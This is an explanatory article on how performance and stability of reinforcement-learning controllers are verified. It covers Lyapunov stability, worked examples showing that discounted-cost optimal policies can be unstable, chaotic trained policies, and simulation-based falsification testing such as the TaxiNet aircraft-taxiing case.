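# Performance verification and stability verification of reinforcement-learning controllers

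## What performance verification and stability verification ask

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control a system by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The program learns a policy, which is a rule that maps the state of the system to a control action and is now usually a neural network. Engineers train such policies to steer robots, cars and aircraft. They don't write the rule by hand and can't determine how the network will behave by reading its weights, so they have to check the policy before they rely on it.

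Performance verification measures how well the trained policy does its task, using a score, a failure rate or a bound on either. Stability verification checks whether the system under control stays near its target state and, usually, whether it converges to that state.

### The closed loop

The cart-pole is a standard test problem for both kinds of verification. A pole is hinged to a cart on a straight track, and the controller can only push the cart left or right. In Seo (2022), *Verification of Adversarially Robust Reinforcement Learning Mechanisms in Autonomous Systems*, a master's thesis at the Georgia Institute of Technology, the pole starts hanging straight down, and the controller has to swing it up and balance it upright. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle from upright, and the rate at which that angle changes. The target is the state in which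 all four are zero. Without control, the hanging pole and the upright pole are both at an equilibrium, a state the system does not leave unless disturbed. If nudged, the hanging pole swings about the bottom, while the upright pole falls.

At each time step, the policy takes the four numbers and outputs a force. The force changes the state, and the new state goes back into the policy. The system and policy together form the closed loop. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, explain the term with a car's cruise control. A closed-loop version corrects for hills and gusts of wind, while an open-loop version holds the accelerator in one position regardless of terrain. Stability is a property of the closed loop, not of the policy alone. The same network controlling a longer pole forms a different closed loop, which may be unstable even if the first was stable.

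Training needs a cost that says how bad each moment is. Seo's running cost for the cart-pole is

x² + v² + 100θ² + 60ω² + 0.01u²,

where x is the cart's position in metres, v its velocity, θ the pole's angle in radians, ω the angle's rate of change and u the force. A tilt of 0.1 radians, about six degrees, therefore costs as much as a cart one metre off its mark, and force is cheap.

Reinforcement-learning algorithms usually minimise a discounted sum of such costs, J = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …, where c₀ is the cost now, c₁ is the cost one step later, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Landers and Doryab write the sum with rewards, which the algorithm maximises; a cost is a reward with a minus sign. Even a discount factor close to 1 can shrink later costs quickly. With γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.01 seconds, the step length in Seo's simulation, a cost one second ahead counts for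 37% of the same cost now, and a cost ten seconds ahead for about 0.004%.

A typical algorithm runs the policy, records the resulting costs, and estimates each state's value, meaning the expected discounted cost from that state onwards. The value of a state should equal the immediate cost plus γ times the value of the next state, and the algorithm uses any mismatch between the two to correct its estimate. It then shifts the policy towards actions with a lower expected cost, and none of these steps has to refer to an equilibrium.

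### What "stable" means

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published the exact definitions in 1892. An equilibrium is stable if, for every distance ε, however small, there is a distance δ such that every trajectory starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if it is stable and every trajectory that starts close enough converges to it.

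Both halves of the definition are necessary. Suppose a controller lets the pole fall whenever it leans slightly to the right, carries it through the bottom, and brings it up again from the left. Every trajectory ends upright, but some that start arbitrarily close to upright make a full turn first, so the equilibrium attracts trajectories without being stable. Landers and Doryab define a stable policy by convergence alone, which omits the first half of the definition, although their test for stability (a Lyapunov function, below) includes it.

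The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the equilibrium. For a cart with a weak motor, it might include tilts of ten degrees but not forty. Asymptotic stability guarantees only that the region includes all states close enough to the equilibrium. Determining how large the region is, and whether it covers the states the machine will encounter, is a separate and often harder problem.

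In a linear system, the next state is a fixed matrix times the present state. The system is marginally stable, on the boundary between stable and unstable, when its state neither converges to equilibrium nor grows without limit. Seo's equations leave out friction. Under the same assumption, a pole hanging from a fixed point would swing forever after a small push, and its linear approximation is marginally stable. Engineers identify marginal stability from the matrix's eigenvalues.

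No one can follow every trajectory forever, and Lyapunov's second contribution was a method that doesn't require it. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state. It is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else in the region of interest, and decreases along every trajectory. The idea is modeled on energy, which a pendulum with friction loses until it comes to rest, but any function with these properties will work, even if it doesn't represent physical energy.

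A simple example is a closed loop whose state is a single number x that halves at every step. Starting from 8, the state runs 8, 4, 2, 1, and the function V = x² runs 64, 16, 4, 1. From any x, the next value of V is (0.5x)² = 0.25x², which is less than x² unless x is zero. This proves, without simulation, that the loop is asymptotically stable from every starting point and for unlimited time.

Small changes to the rule produce the other cases:

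- If x becomes −x, then V never changes. The state flips between 8 and −8 forever, which is marginal stability.
- If x becomes 1.1x, then V grows, and so does the state.
- If x becomes x³, the next value of V is x⁶, which is less than x² only while x lies strictly between −1 and 1 (and is not zero). From 0.9 the state runs 0.73, 0.39, 0.06; from 1.1 it runs 1.33, 2.36, 13.1. The region of attraction is the interval from −1 to 1, without its end points.

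The last rule is a simple example of the difficulty with real controllers. The closed loop converges very fast close to the target, but a test that starts at 0.9 does not show what happens from a start at 1.1.

### The two questions as logical claims

Written out, a performance claim usually has one of these forms:

- *Average:* for starting states drawn from a distribution D, the expected cost over T steps is at most c.
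- *Failure rate:* for starting states drawn from D, the probability that a run of T steps fails is at most p.

The claim of asymptotic stability over a region R has two parts:

- *Staying near:* for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for every starting state within δ of the equilibrium and every time t, the state at time t is within ε of it.
- *Converging:* for every starting state in R, the distance to the equilibrium tends to zero as t grows without limit.

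A performance claim holds only for the chosen distribution D, length T and threshold. Seo, for instance, adds up the distance from the target over the last five seconds of each cart-pole run and counts a total above 30 as a failure. Another engineer could defend ten seconds and a threshold of 20, and would report a different failure rate for the same policy. A stability claim leaves no such freedom once the equilibrium, the region and the model of the system are fixed, but the choice of model still limits what the claim covers. In their list of common test problems, Landers and Doryab describe stability for the cart-pole with respect to a fifth-degree polynomial approximation of its dynamics, so a proof of stability does not automatically apply to the cart itself.

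One failed run does not refute the claim that the failure rate is at most 1%; it only contributes to an estimate of that rate. The stability claim, by contrast, is false if the system never converges from even one starting state in R, even if a random draw from D would almost never produce that state. Such a state is hard to identify from a run because convergence depends on what happens in the limit. A pole that is still swaying after twenty seconds might settle later. A finite run can't show whether the system converges unless the system comes to rest somewhere else or repeats a state exactly.

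Performance claims can also take a worst-case form. Landers and Doryab describe a method called CROP that computes a lower bound on the total reward under every disturbance of the policy's inputs up to a given size. This bound still concerns only the reward, so a closed loop can have a high guaranteed reward and never come to rest.

### Where the division comes from

Seo writes that verification in intelligent control "can be largely divided into performance verification and stability verification". In the thesis, performance verification measures how well a controller performs after data-driven training, mainly by testing the learned model repeatedly. Seo lists three methods. Sensitivity analysis measures the largest change in output that a given change in input can cause. Falsification searches for conditions under which the controller fails. Adversarial robustness tests expose the controller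 to attack signals of varying strength and form. Stability verification monitors unstable states that may arise while the policy is still learning. Seo bases it on marginal stability or Lyapunov theory and gives the example of reachability analysis, which computes the states or outputs that a system can reach.

This version of the division confuses what engineers check with when they check it. The claim being checked is a firmer basis for the division than the timing or the tool. Engineers can verify the stability of a finished policy, and they can track the score during training. For finished policies, Landers and Doryab describe Viper, a method that turns a trained network into a decision tree, after which a solver can look for a Lyapunov function for the tree. The technique does not determine the kind of verification either, since a search for failures can target instability.

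Seo's own references are hard to fit to this division, because the three works cited for the definition of performance verification all involve stability or Lyapunov theory. One is a paper by Zhu and Guo on "stable adaptive neurocontrol", which Seo cites again a few lines later as an example of Lyapunov theory. Another, by Berkenkamp and colleagues, has "stability guarantees" in its title. The third is a book on reinforcement learning for feedback control whose subtitle, *A Lyapunov-Based Approach*, is missing from Seo's bibliography.

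Seo credits the division of verification into performance and stability to Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018), in *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, but the survey does not contain it. Xiang and colleagues arrange their material by application and technique: autonomous driving, architectures for safe monitoring, neural-network control, the learning of specifications, safe reinforcement learning, and the verification and testing of neural networks.

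The closest passage in the survey is a short section on assuring stability while a controller learns the optimal policy. As an algorithm tunes the network's weights on a running system, errors in the partly learned controller can make the system's state grow without bound. Xiang and colleagues name two remedies, persistence of excitation (which requires the system's signals to stay varied enough to learn from) and concurrent learning. Researchers combine both with a Lyapunov analysis. Seo's phrase about instability "during policy learning" fits this passage and may come from it. But most of the survey's stability results are proofs that accompany a controller's design and involve no monitor.

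The survey by Xiang and colleagues does not always follow Seo's division. Seo puts sensitivity on the performance side and reachability on the stability side, but the survey treats both, along with falsification, under a single heading. One of the methods it describes uses sensitivity to compute reachability. The method bounds how far the output can move around each simulated input, which yields a set that contains all possible outputs. The survey also describes Underminer, a tool that generates tests to find runs of a control system that fail to converge, and that can use Lyapunov functions to distinguish them from runs that converge. Underminer applies falsification to stability, a combination that Seo's scheme does not include.

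Even "marginal stability" looks doubtful as a heading. Seo's reference for it is a paper by Zribi and colleagues on a neural-network controller. According to Xiang and colleagues, that paper uses a "margin stability term" to adjust the training speed to the system's robustness. This sounds like a stability margin, which measures how much the system may differ from its model before the closed loop can become unstable. The term "marginal stability" normally refers to something else, the boundary case between stability and instability.

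The division is therefore Seo's summary of the field rather than an established taxonomy, but it is still reasonable. Control engineers have long treated performance and stability separately, and *Reinforcement learning for control* (2018), a review by Busoniu, de Bruin and colleagues, has the subtitle *Performance, stability, and deep approximators*.

### Other taxonomies, and the place of safety

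Other authors divide the field differently. Pullum (2022), in *Review of Metrics to Measure the Stability, Robustness and Resilience*, sorts the literature by the three behaviours in the title. Landers and Doryab classify by method: simplifying the policy until a solver can handle it, building a barrier that blocks unsafe actions, computing reachable states, and searching a graph of the system's transitions. They discuss performance mostly in terms of the reward lost to verification, comparing the reward of a verified policy with that of the best unrestricted one. Their example is a small grid world in which a safe detour around a pit takes two extra moves.

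The most recent of these surveys, by Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, covers checks made after training and uses three axes. The first separates formal methods, which cover every case in a set, from probabilistic ones, which bound or estimate the chance of a violation. The second separates stepwise from multi-step verification. The third is the strength of the guarantee. (Their conclusion lists the "objective" of verification in place of the third.)

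The second axis bears most directly on stability. A stepwise check determines whether the network gives a forbidden output for any input in a given set. For example, it can test whether a robot with an obstacle straight ahead could ever choose "forward", given some noise in its sensors. It does not model the robot's surroundings. A multi-step check follows the closed loop through time. As Marzari and colleagues point out, a policy can pass the stepwise check at every step and still end in an accident, because small errors accumulate. Stability verification is multi-step. A Lyapunov function reduces unlimited time to a condition on a single step, but that step involves the whole closed loop, so the check needs a model of the system as well as the network.

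Marzari and colleagues' comparison of tools has columns for robustness, safety and the ability to map out unsafe regions, but none for performance or stability. They list a method based on neural Lyapunov functions under safety, and do not include average cost among the properties.

Safety is distinct from both performance and stability. Landers and Doryab informally define it as the requirement that nothing bad ever happens, in contrast to liveness, which requires that something good eventually happens. Marzari and colleagues call a closed loop safe if, from every starting state in a given set, the state stays out of the unsafe set at all later times. Like stability, safety is a claim about all states and all times, but it doesn't involve an equilibrium or require convergence, and a single finite run that enters the unsafe set disproves it.

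The cart-pole shows the difference between safety and stability. Landers and Doryab list the two properties separately for it, with safety meaning that the pole's angle, or the cart's displacement, stays within a set range. If the limit is ten degrees, a pole that sways forever between plus and minus five degrees is safe but not asymptotically stable. A controller that always brings the pole to rest upright, but needs three metres of travel on a two-metre track, converges in the equations but would wreck the machine. Asymptotic stability requires the system both to stay near the equilibrium and to converge to it. Staying near resembles a safety claim and converging resembles a liveness claim, so a proof of safety can establish at most the first.

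Safety is less sharply separated from performance. In a system with random disturbances, it may be impossible to guarantee that the system never enters the unsafe set, so engineers instead require a low probability of entering it within a fixed number of steps. Landers and Doryab describe a tool, MOSAIC, that bounds this probability. A safety claim of this kind is also a performance claim, because it concerns a failure rate over a finite time.

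## Why a good score does not prove stability, or the reverse

The policy with the lowest discounted cost may not bring the state to the target, even if the cost rises with distance from the target, so that a state that diverges incurs a higher cost at every step. Rudolf Kalman, who solved the standard optimal-control problem for linear systems, warned that engineers often assume "tacitly and incorrectly" that an optimal controller is stable (quoted in Granzotto, 2019, *Near-optimal control of discrete-time nonlinear systems with stability guarantees*).

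### An optimal policy that is unstable

A system with a single number as its state is enough to show the error. The example below comes from Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*. The state x doubles at every step unless the controller acts:

x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k),

where k counts the steps and u is the control. The target is x = 0, and each step costs x² + u².

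The lowest possible discounted cost from x has the form Px², where the number P depends on the discount factor γ. The rule that links each state's value to the next one's gives

Px² = minimum over u of [x² + u² + γP(2x + u)²].

Write s for γP. The expression in brackets is smallest at u = −2sx/(1 + s), and the next state is then Fx, with

F = 2/(1 + s).

Putting this u back into the equation for P, and multiplying by γ, gives

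s² + (1 − 5γ)s − γ = 0,

which has one positive solution. Control engineers call an equation of this kind a Riccati equation.

Under the optimal policy, the closed loop multiplies x by F at every step. It is asymptotically stable when F is below 1, which means s is above 1. Setting s = 1 in the equation gives 2 − 6γ = 0, or γ = 1/3. Since s rises with γ, the optimal policy is stable for γ above 1/3, marginally stable at 1/3 and unstable below it. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) gives the same threshold.

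| γ | P | F | x after 10 steps, from x = 1 | x after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.24 | 1.38 | 25 | about 11 million |
| 0.3 | 2.84 | 1.08 | 2.2 | 47 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.56 | 0.72 | 0.04 | under 0.000001 |
| 1 | 4.24 | 0.38 | 0.00007 | under 0.000001 |

At γ = 0.2, the optimal policy makes the state diverge, yet its discounted cost is finite. The cost grows by a factor of F², about 1.91, at each step, but discounting multiplies its weight by 0.2, so each term in the sum is 0.38 times the one before. The total is 2.24x², the lowest of any policy, while every stable policy of the form u = −Kx costs more than 2.5x². An algorithm that minimizes the discounted cost exactly will therefore reject all of the stable linear policies.

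### What a short test misses

The case γ = 0.3 is harder to detect. Suppose an engineer starts the system at x = 1, runs it for ten steps and counts any value above 5 as a failure. The policy passes because the state reaches only 2.2 by then, although it would have crossed 5 at step 21.

An engineer would see the problem in a longer run only by looking at the state. Each term of the discounted cost is now 0.35 times the one before, so the first ten steps contain more than 99.99% of the infinite sum, and running fifty would barely change the score. The score is accurate and the policy is optimal, but the discounted cost does not measure whether the state converges.

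### How much growth discounting allows

*Stabilization with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2016) explains the general mechanism for linear systems with quadratic costs. If we multiply the state and the control at step k by γ^(k/2), the discounted problem becomes an undiscounted one for a scaled system. Solving this problem makes the scaled state converge, but the real state can still grow by any factor below 1/√γ per step. That limit is 2.24 at γ = 0.2 and only 1.005 at γ = 0.99, but even growth at the lower rate compounds to about 150-fold over 1,000 steps.

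The same thing happens in continuous time. If a cost's weight decays as e^(−t/τ), the calculation in *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) allows the state to grow at any rate below 1/(2τ).

Raising the discount factor γ can make the optimal policy unstable, even when the system is stable without control. *Discounted LQR* (De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two state variables. Without control, the system converges slowly to its target, since its matrix has eigenvalues 0.97 and −0.97. The optimal policy is stable for γ below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12, and stable again above that. When γ is near zero, the policy does almost nothing, so the system still converges. A slightly higher γ puts more weight on the future, and the policy then acts strongly enough to destabilise the system.

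For the unstable range, de Brusse and colleagues computed another policy that stabilises the system. From their starting state, its cost is less than 0.1% above the optimum, and 16 other starting states gave similar results. Their method searches for the stabilising policy nearest to the optimal one, so the policy it finds may be only just stable. Still, a test that estimates cost from random runs would rarely detect such a small difference, so it would rarely distinguish this policy from the optimal one, which doesn't converge.

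### A stable policy with a poor score

Now take the doubling system again and apply u = −1.01x. The closed loop multiplies x by 0.99 at every step, so it is asymptotically stable from every starting state. Without discounting, its total cost is

(1 + 1.01²)x² / (1 − 0.99²) = 101.5x²,

about 24 times the optimum of 4.24x². It needs 459 steps to bring the state within 1% of its starting value, where the optimal policy needs five. A proof of asymptotic stability holds equally for both.

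*A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory* (Kretchmar, 2000) describes a trade-off in which a more aggressive controller generally performs better but is closer to instability, and robust control gives up some performance to guarantee stability. In the doubling system, too little control causes instability, as does too much. The policy u = −Kx is stable for K between 1 and 3, and its undiscounted cost is lowest at K = 1.62. At K = 2.99, the state overshoots the target at every step, and the cost is about 500x². The cost grows without limit as K approaches 1 or 3, so stability alone does not guarantee that the cost stays below any fixed multiple of x².

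### When the cheapest policy is stable

Minimising a cost can still be a good way to obtain stability. Without discounting, the intuition at the start of this section is nearly right. If every step costs at least x² and the infinite sum is finite, the individual costs must tend to zero, and so must x. With discounting, as Granzotto points out, a finite sum only forces the *discounted* costs towards zero, and the costs themselves may diverge.

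Even the undiscounted argument requires a cost that depends on the state. Granzotto considers an unstable system whose cost is u² alone. The optimal policy is to keep u at zero, which gives a total cost of zero. Under that policy, x in the doubling system doubles forever. Control engineers rule out such cases by requiring that no part of the state can grow without eventually affecting the cost, a condition called detectability.

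For costs discounted by a factor γ, Gaitsgory and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is stable under two conditions. The immediate cost must grow with distance from the target, and the value V of each state must be at most C times the smallest possible immediate cost there, with C below 1/(1 − γ). Under the optimal policy, V equals the immediate cost plus γ times the next state's value, so the next value is (V − cost)/γ. Since the cost is at least V/C, the next value is at most V(1 − 1/C)/γ, which is less than V exactly when C is below 1/(1 − γ).

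In the doubling system C equals P, and the condition holds for γ above 0.75. The true threshold is 1/3, so the condition is stricter than necessary, but checking it requires only an upper bound on V, not the optimal policy. Gaitsgory and colleagues also show that the condition holds for γ close enough to 1 if some control can drive the cost to zero exponentially fast. Postoyan and colleagues prove a weaker property for general nonlinear systems that meet certain controllability and detectability conditions. For any bounded set of starting states and any neighbourhood of the target, the optimal policy brings the state from that set into that neighbourhood if γ is close enough to 1.

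Discounting makes learning easier, which is a reason not to set γ close to 1. Granzotto gives an error bound for value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly updates its estimate of every state's value. If each step's cost is at most M, the error after d updates is at most Mγ^(d+1)/(1 − γ). After 100 updates, the bound is 0.00024M for γ = 0.9 but 36M for γ = 0.99. Without discounting, policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, usually has to start from a stable policy. *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs* (2024) notes that discounting can remove this requirement, because an unstable policy may have a finite discounted cost.

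The larger obstacle for learned controllers is that these theorems concern optimal policies, while training produces approximate ones. Gaitsgory and colleagues extend their result to approximate policies if the error at each state is a small enough fraction of that state's value or, near the target, below a small fixed amount. The system then converges to a neighbourhood of the target whose size depends on that fixed amount. An average score over random starts does not establish that the error is within these limits at every state.

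### Chaotic motion in high-scoring policies

The gap between score and stability has also been measured in trained neural networks. The usual measure of stability is the maximal Lyapunov exponent, λ. If two trajectories start a tiny distance d apart, in the direction that separates them fastest, their distance after t steps is about d·e^(λt). Neighbouring trajectories therefore converge if λ is negative and separate if it is positive. For the doubling system at γ = 0.2, λ is ln F, or 0.32.

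A positive Lyapunov exponent doesn't by itself mean chaos, because an unstable equilibrium can also produce one (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023, *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*). In chaotic motion, neighbouring trajectories separate exponentially but stay within a bounded region, so a small error in measuring the state soon makes prediction impossible.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 on seven simulated tasks, running each algorithm three times per task. The tasks were balancing a cart-pole, swinging up a cart-pole, moving a point mass, making a two-legged walker stand, walk and run, and making a "cheetah" run. For each policy, they took 20 starting states, shifted each by 0.0001 in every dimension, and tracked the distance between the original and shifted trajectories for 1,000 steps.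 *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already computed maximal Lyapunov exponents under trained policies, but averaged them over learning methods to characterise the tasks.

On the point mass and the cart-pole, SAC and TD3 produced negative exponents. On the walker and cheetah tasks, all three algorithms produced chaotic motion. For example, Dreamer V3 scored 949 out of 1,000 at walking, with an exponent of 0.16. At that rate, a disturbance doubles about every four steps, and an error of 0.0001 grows to about 1 in under 60 steps.

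Walking has no equilibrium, so a positive exponent there does not mean the controller failed to settle at a target. A walker placed a centimetre further along its track may stay a centimetre ahead, which gives an exponent of zero at best. Balancing the cart-pole is a clearer case. Dreamer V3 scored 979, but its exponent was 0.025, and the state kept orbiting within a high-reward region instead of converging. Young and Pugeault also measured how the *rewards* of neighbouring runs separate. On the point-mass and cart-pole tasks, the rewards converged even where Dreamer V3's states did not, so the chaos could not be detected from the score.

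Discounting can also hide some of this motion. Wang and colleagues show that if λ is below −ln γ, a small change in the starting state changes the discounted cost only in proportion, even though the trajectories separate. For γ = 0.99, which Young and Pugeault used for SAC and TD3, that threshold is about 0.01. When λ exceeds the threshold, the cost can become fractal, varying sharply at every scale, so a test may find large differences between almost identical starts. Young and Pugeault observed such differences in total reward with SAC on the walking task, although the policy did well on average.

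The most direct evidence comes from changing a policy's stability while leaving its score almost the same. In the 2024 experiments, Young and Pugeault trained Dreamer V3 with an added penalty on predicted trajectories that spread apart. *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) instead takes a finished policy, records its highest-scoring trajectory out of 128, and trains the policy further to follow that trajectory, without the original reward.

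| Task and algorithm | Change | Score before → after | Exponent before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass, Dreamer V3 | Spread penalty | 870 → 881 | 0.033 → −0.028 |
| Walker standing, Dreamer V3 | Spread penalty | 973 → 962 | 0.169 → 0.065 |
| Walker walking, SAC | GIFT | 976 → 974 | 0.066 → 0.005 |
| Humanoid walking, SAC | GIFT | 920 → 940 | 0.192 → 0.003 |
| Humanoid standing, PPO | GIFT | 84 → 13 | 0.012 → 0.004 |

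On the point mass, the two versions differed by about 1% in score, but the exponent changed sign. On the walker's walking task with SAC, the score changed by 0.1% while the exponent fell fourteenfold. On the cart-pole swing-up, however, the penalty raised the exponent slightly. Young and Pugeault write that GIFT lowers exponents about tenfold for both SAC and PPO, another standard algorithm, but their figures support this only for SAC. With PPO, the largest reduction was about threefold, and on one task the exponent rose.

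Young and Pugeault attribute the chaos partly to rewards that constrain only some dimensions of the state. The humanoid's walking reward depends on the height, angle and speed of its torso, which leaves much of the motion of its limbs unconstrained. As in Granzotto's example with the cost u², optimisation need not control the parts of the state that the reward or cost omits, and a discount factor of 0.99 cannot make up for the omission.

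A more stable controller can also perform worse, as the PPO humanoid shows. Before the extra training, it scored 84 out of 1,000 at standing, against 937 for SAC, yet its exponent was less than a fifth of SAC's. The extra training lowered its exponent further and reduced its score to 13. At that score, the robot is presumably on the floor for most of the run, where small disturbances grow slowly.

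## Testing performance in simulation

An engineer can calculate the performance of the doubling system by hand, but not that of a neural network that flies an aircraft. Instead, engineers usually run the closed loop in a simulator many times, under varied conditions, and score the results.

### The test loop

Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VerifAI*, describe a toolkit of that name from the University of California, Berkeley, which automates this work. Seo's tests use it, and PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists a release from May 2026. One round of testing goes as follows:

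1. Choose the parameters to vary and a range for each. For a cart-pole controller trained with PPO, Dreossi and colleagues varied the cart's starting position and rotation, and the pole's mass and length.
2. Sample a combination of values. A passive sampler ignores earlier results. It may draw at random or follow a Halton sequence, which spreads the points evenly. An active sampler uses the scores of earlier runs to pick the next point.
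3. Simulate the closed loop under those conditions.
4. Score the trajectory against a specification.
5. Record each failure in an error table, with one row per failure and one column per parameter.
6. Analyse the table to find which conditions the failures share.
7. Retrain the policy with those conditions in mind, and test it again.

The cart-pole controller failed in 38 of 1,000 runs. Dreossi and colleagues describe the sampling in one place as guided by the reward and in another as random. This result is an estimate of the failure rate over the chosen ranges only if the sampling was random, because a guided search is designed to find failures.

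### Falsification as optimisation

Falsification needs a score that shows how close a passing run came to failing. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) used such a score to test TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A neural network estimates the plane's position from a camera image, and a handwritten controller steers. The network learned from images, not by reinforcement learning, but the test loop is the same.

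The plane starts up to 8 metres off the centreline. Within 10 seconds it must come within 1.5 metres, and it must stay there until the run ends at 30 seconds. The score, called the robustness ρ, is then

ρ = 1.5 − (largest distance from the centreline after the first 10 seconds).

A plane that later strays by at most 1.1 metres gets ρ = 0.4, and one that ends up 20 metres away gets at most −18.5. A negative ρ means a failure, so falsification searches for the conditions that minimise ρ and stops once it is below zero. The simulator supplies no derivatives, so the search uses methods that need only the values of ρ. Cross-entropy sampling, for example, repeatedly shifts its distribution towards the conditions that gave the lowest values. In a variant called adaptive stress testing, a second reinforcement-learning program chooses the disturbances and looks for the most probable failure. *Co-simulation-Based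 Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies this variant to ships.

This works only if the score falls as the conditions approach a failure. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) tested well-trained policies, including a cart-pole policy that failed in 226 of 100,000 random tests. For each method, they averaged the number of tests needed to find the first failure over 20 repetitions. The second task in the table is the mountain car, which must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill.

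| Method | Cart-pole | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 492 | 2,177 |
| MDPFuzz, guided mainly by reward | 2,341 | 96 |
| QD, guided mainly by reward | 1,617 | 656 |
| Hardest starts first (Lin and colleagues) | 63 | 444 |

On the mountain car, low-reward runs surround the failures, so the reward guides the search to them. On the cart-pole, every passing run earns exactly 500 points, one per step, whether the pole stands still or sways within its 12-degree limit. The reward therefore can't guide the search toward failures, and the guided methods did several times worse than chance. A robustness score, such as 12 degrees minus the largest tilt, would at least separate near misses from other passing runs.

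Lin and colleagues' method spreads its tests evenly without using the reward, beginning where the engineer expects the task to be hardest. For the cart-pole, that means starting far from the target and moving fast. The method depends on the engineer's guess being good. On the mountain car, the failures were some distance from where they were expected, and MDPFuzz found one in fewer tests.

### From failures to a better controller

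Fremont and colleagues simulated about 4,000 random TaxiNet runs. Only 55% met the specification, and in 9% the plane left the runway. Plotting ρ against each parameter showed that TaxiNet failed consistently in the early morning. The plane also veered off the runway when it started 1,350 to 1,500 metres along, where another runway crosses and hides the markings.

The system performed erratically on clear afternoons, although the light was good. The researchers noticed that the plane's own shadow moved across the camera image at those hours. When they reran the tests with shadows switched off in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. They also repeated the failed runs using the plane's true position instead of the network's estimates. Every run then passed, so the fault was in the network, not the steering.

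Retraining helped, though not always in the way one would expect:

| Training images | Runs meeting the specification | Runs leaving the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| New set, drawn at random from the test conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set, drawn with a Halton sequence | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set, with extra images of the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version did better near the crossing than the two before it, but worse on the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues also trained the 82% version further, with 20% more images. More images of the general kind raised the figure to 85%. Images from the conditions where the controller failed most left it at 82%, and images of the crossing alone reduced it to 73%. Training on failures can therefore make a controller worse overall, so a retrained controller needs the whole test again, not just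 the cases it used to fail.

*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) searches for failures during training and adds each one to the scenarios from which the policy learns. Even a policy trained for the worst case can still have many failures. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), a second driving policy was trained among cars that often braked without warning, but a formal check still found 11,059 regions of inputs that violated the safety condition. Simulations from representative points in those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 when the other cars braked hard.

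Failures recorded during training also become outdated as the policy changes. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran situations recorded while a parking policy was still learning, this time with the finished policy. The finished policy passed more than half of the situations recorded as failures, but failed 20 that had been recorded as passes.

### Searching with a cheaper model

A single run in a detailed simulator can take tens of seconds, so several recent methods use a faster model to choose which tests to run. Xu and colleagues train a neural network on the policy's training log to predict how a whole episode will unfold. They use the network to score thousands of candidate tests, then run only 50 in the real simulator. On the parking task, those 50 tests exposed 14.5 new failures on average, against 11.2 for the best competing predictor and 0.5 for random sampling. For a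 simulated humanoid, the figures were 21.5 against 17.6 for the best competitor (a gap that could be due to chance), and for a self-driving car, 12.2 against 6.8. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) test a stand-in system that is easier to test and correct its results with a few tests on the real target. They found up to twice as many failures as random sampling in driving, manipulation and quadruped tasks.

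A learned model predicts failures poorly when its training data contains none. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined simulators trained on 10,000 recorded moments of a four-legged robot walking, with no falls. Policies trained in these simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes there, but in all 80 episodes in a physics simulator. Xu and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem because their training log includes failures and they check every proposed test in the real simulator. Their search can still miss failures that the model does not predict.

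### Sensitivity analysis and perturbed signals

Sensitivity analysis measures how strongly each parameter affects the result. A common measure takes the derivative of the score Y with respect to a parameter p, squares it and averages it over the whole range of conditions:

sensitivity to p = average of (∂Y/∂p)².

The square prevents an effect that is positive in one part of the range from cancelling a negative one elsewhere.

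*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) applies this measure to a cart-pole without a controller, letting the pole fall from near upright. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to closed loops and finds that the ranking depends on the controller. Cart friction ranked fifth with a policy trained on a simplified linear model without this friction, but ninth with a policy trained on a fuller model of the laboratory equipment. A ranking for the uncontrolled system can therefore mislead an engineer about the closed loop. The policy trained on the linear model failed in the laboratory, and the omitted friction may be one of the main reasons.

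Perturbation tests corrupt the signals between the policy and the system. *Gimitest* (2026) presents a testing tool and gives the example of a spacecraft that crashes on landing because its policy received misleading observations. *RL Robustness Analysis* (2024) describes a search over changes in steering, friction and sensor noise, which exposed driving-policy failures that standard evaluation had missed. Seo instead perturbs the training data.

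### Seo's cart-pole experiments

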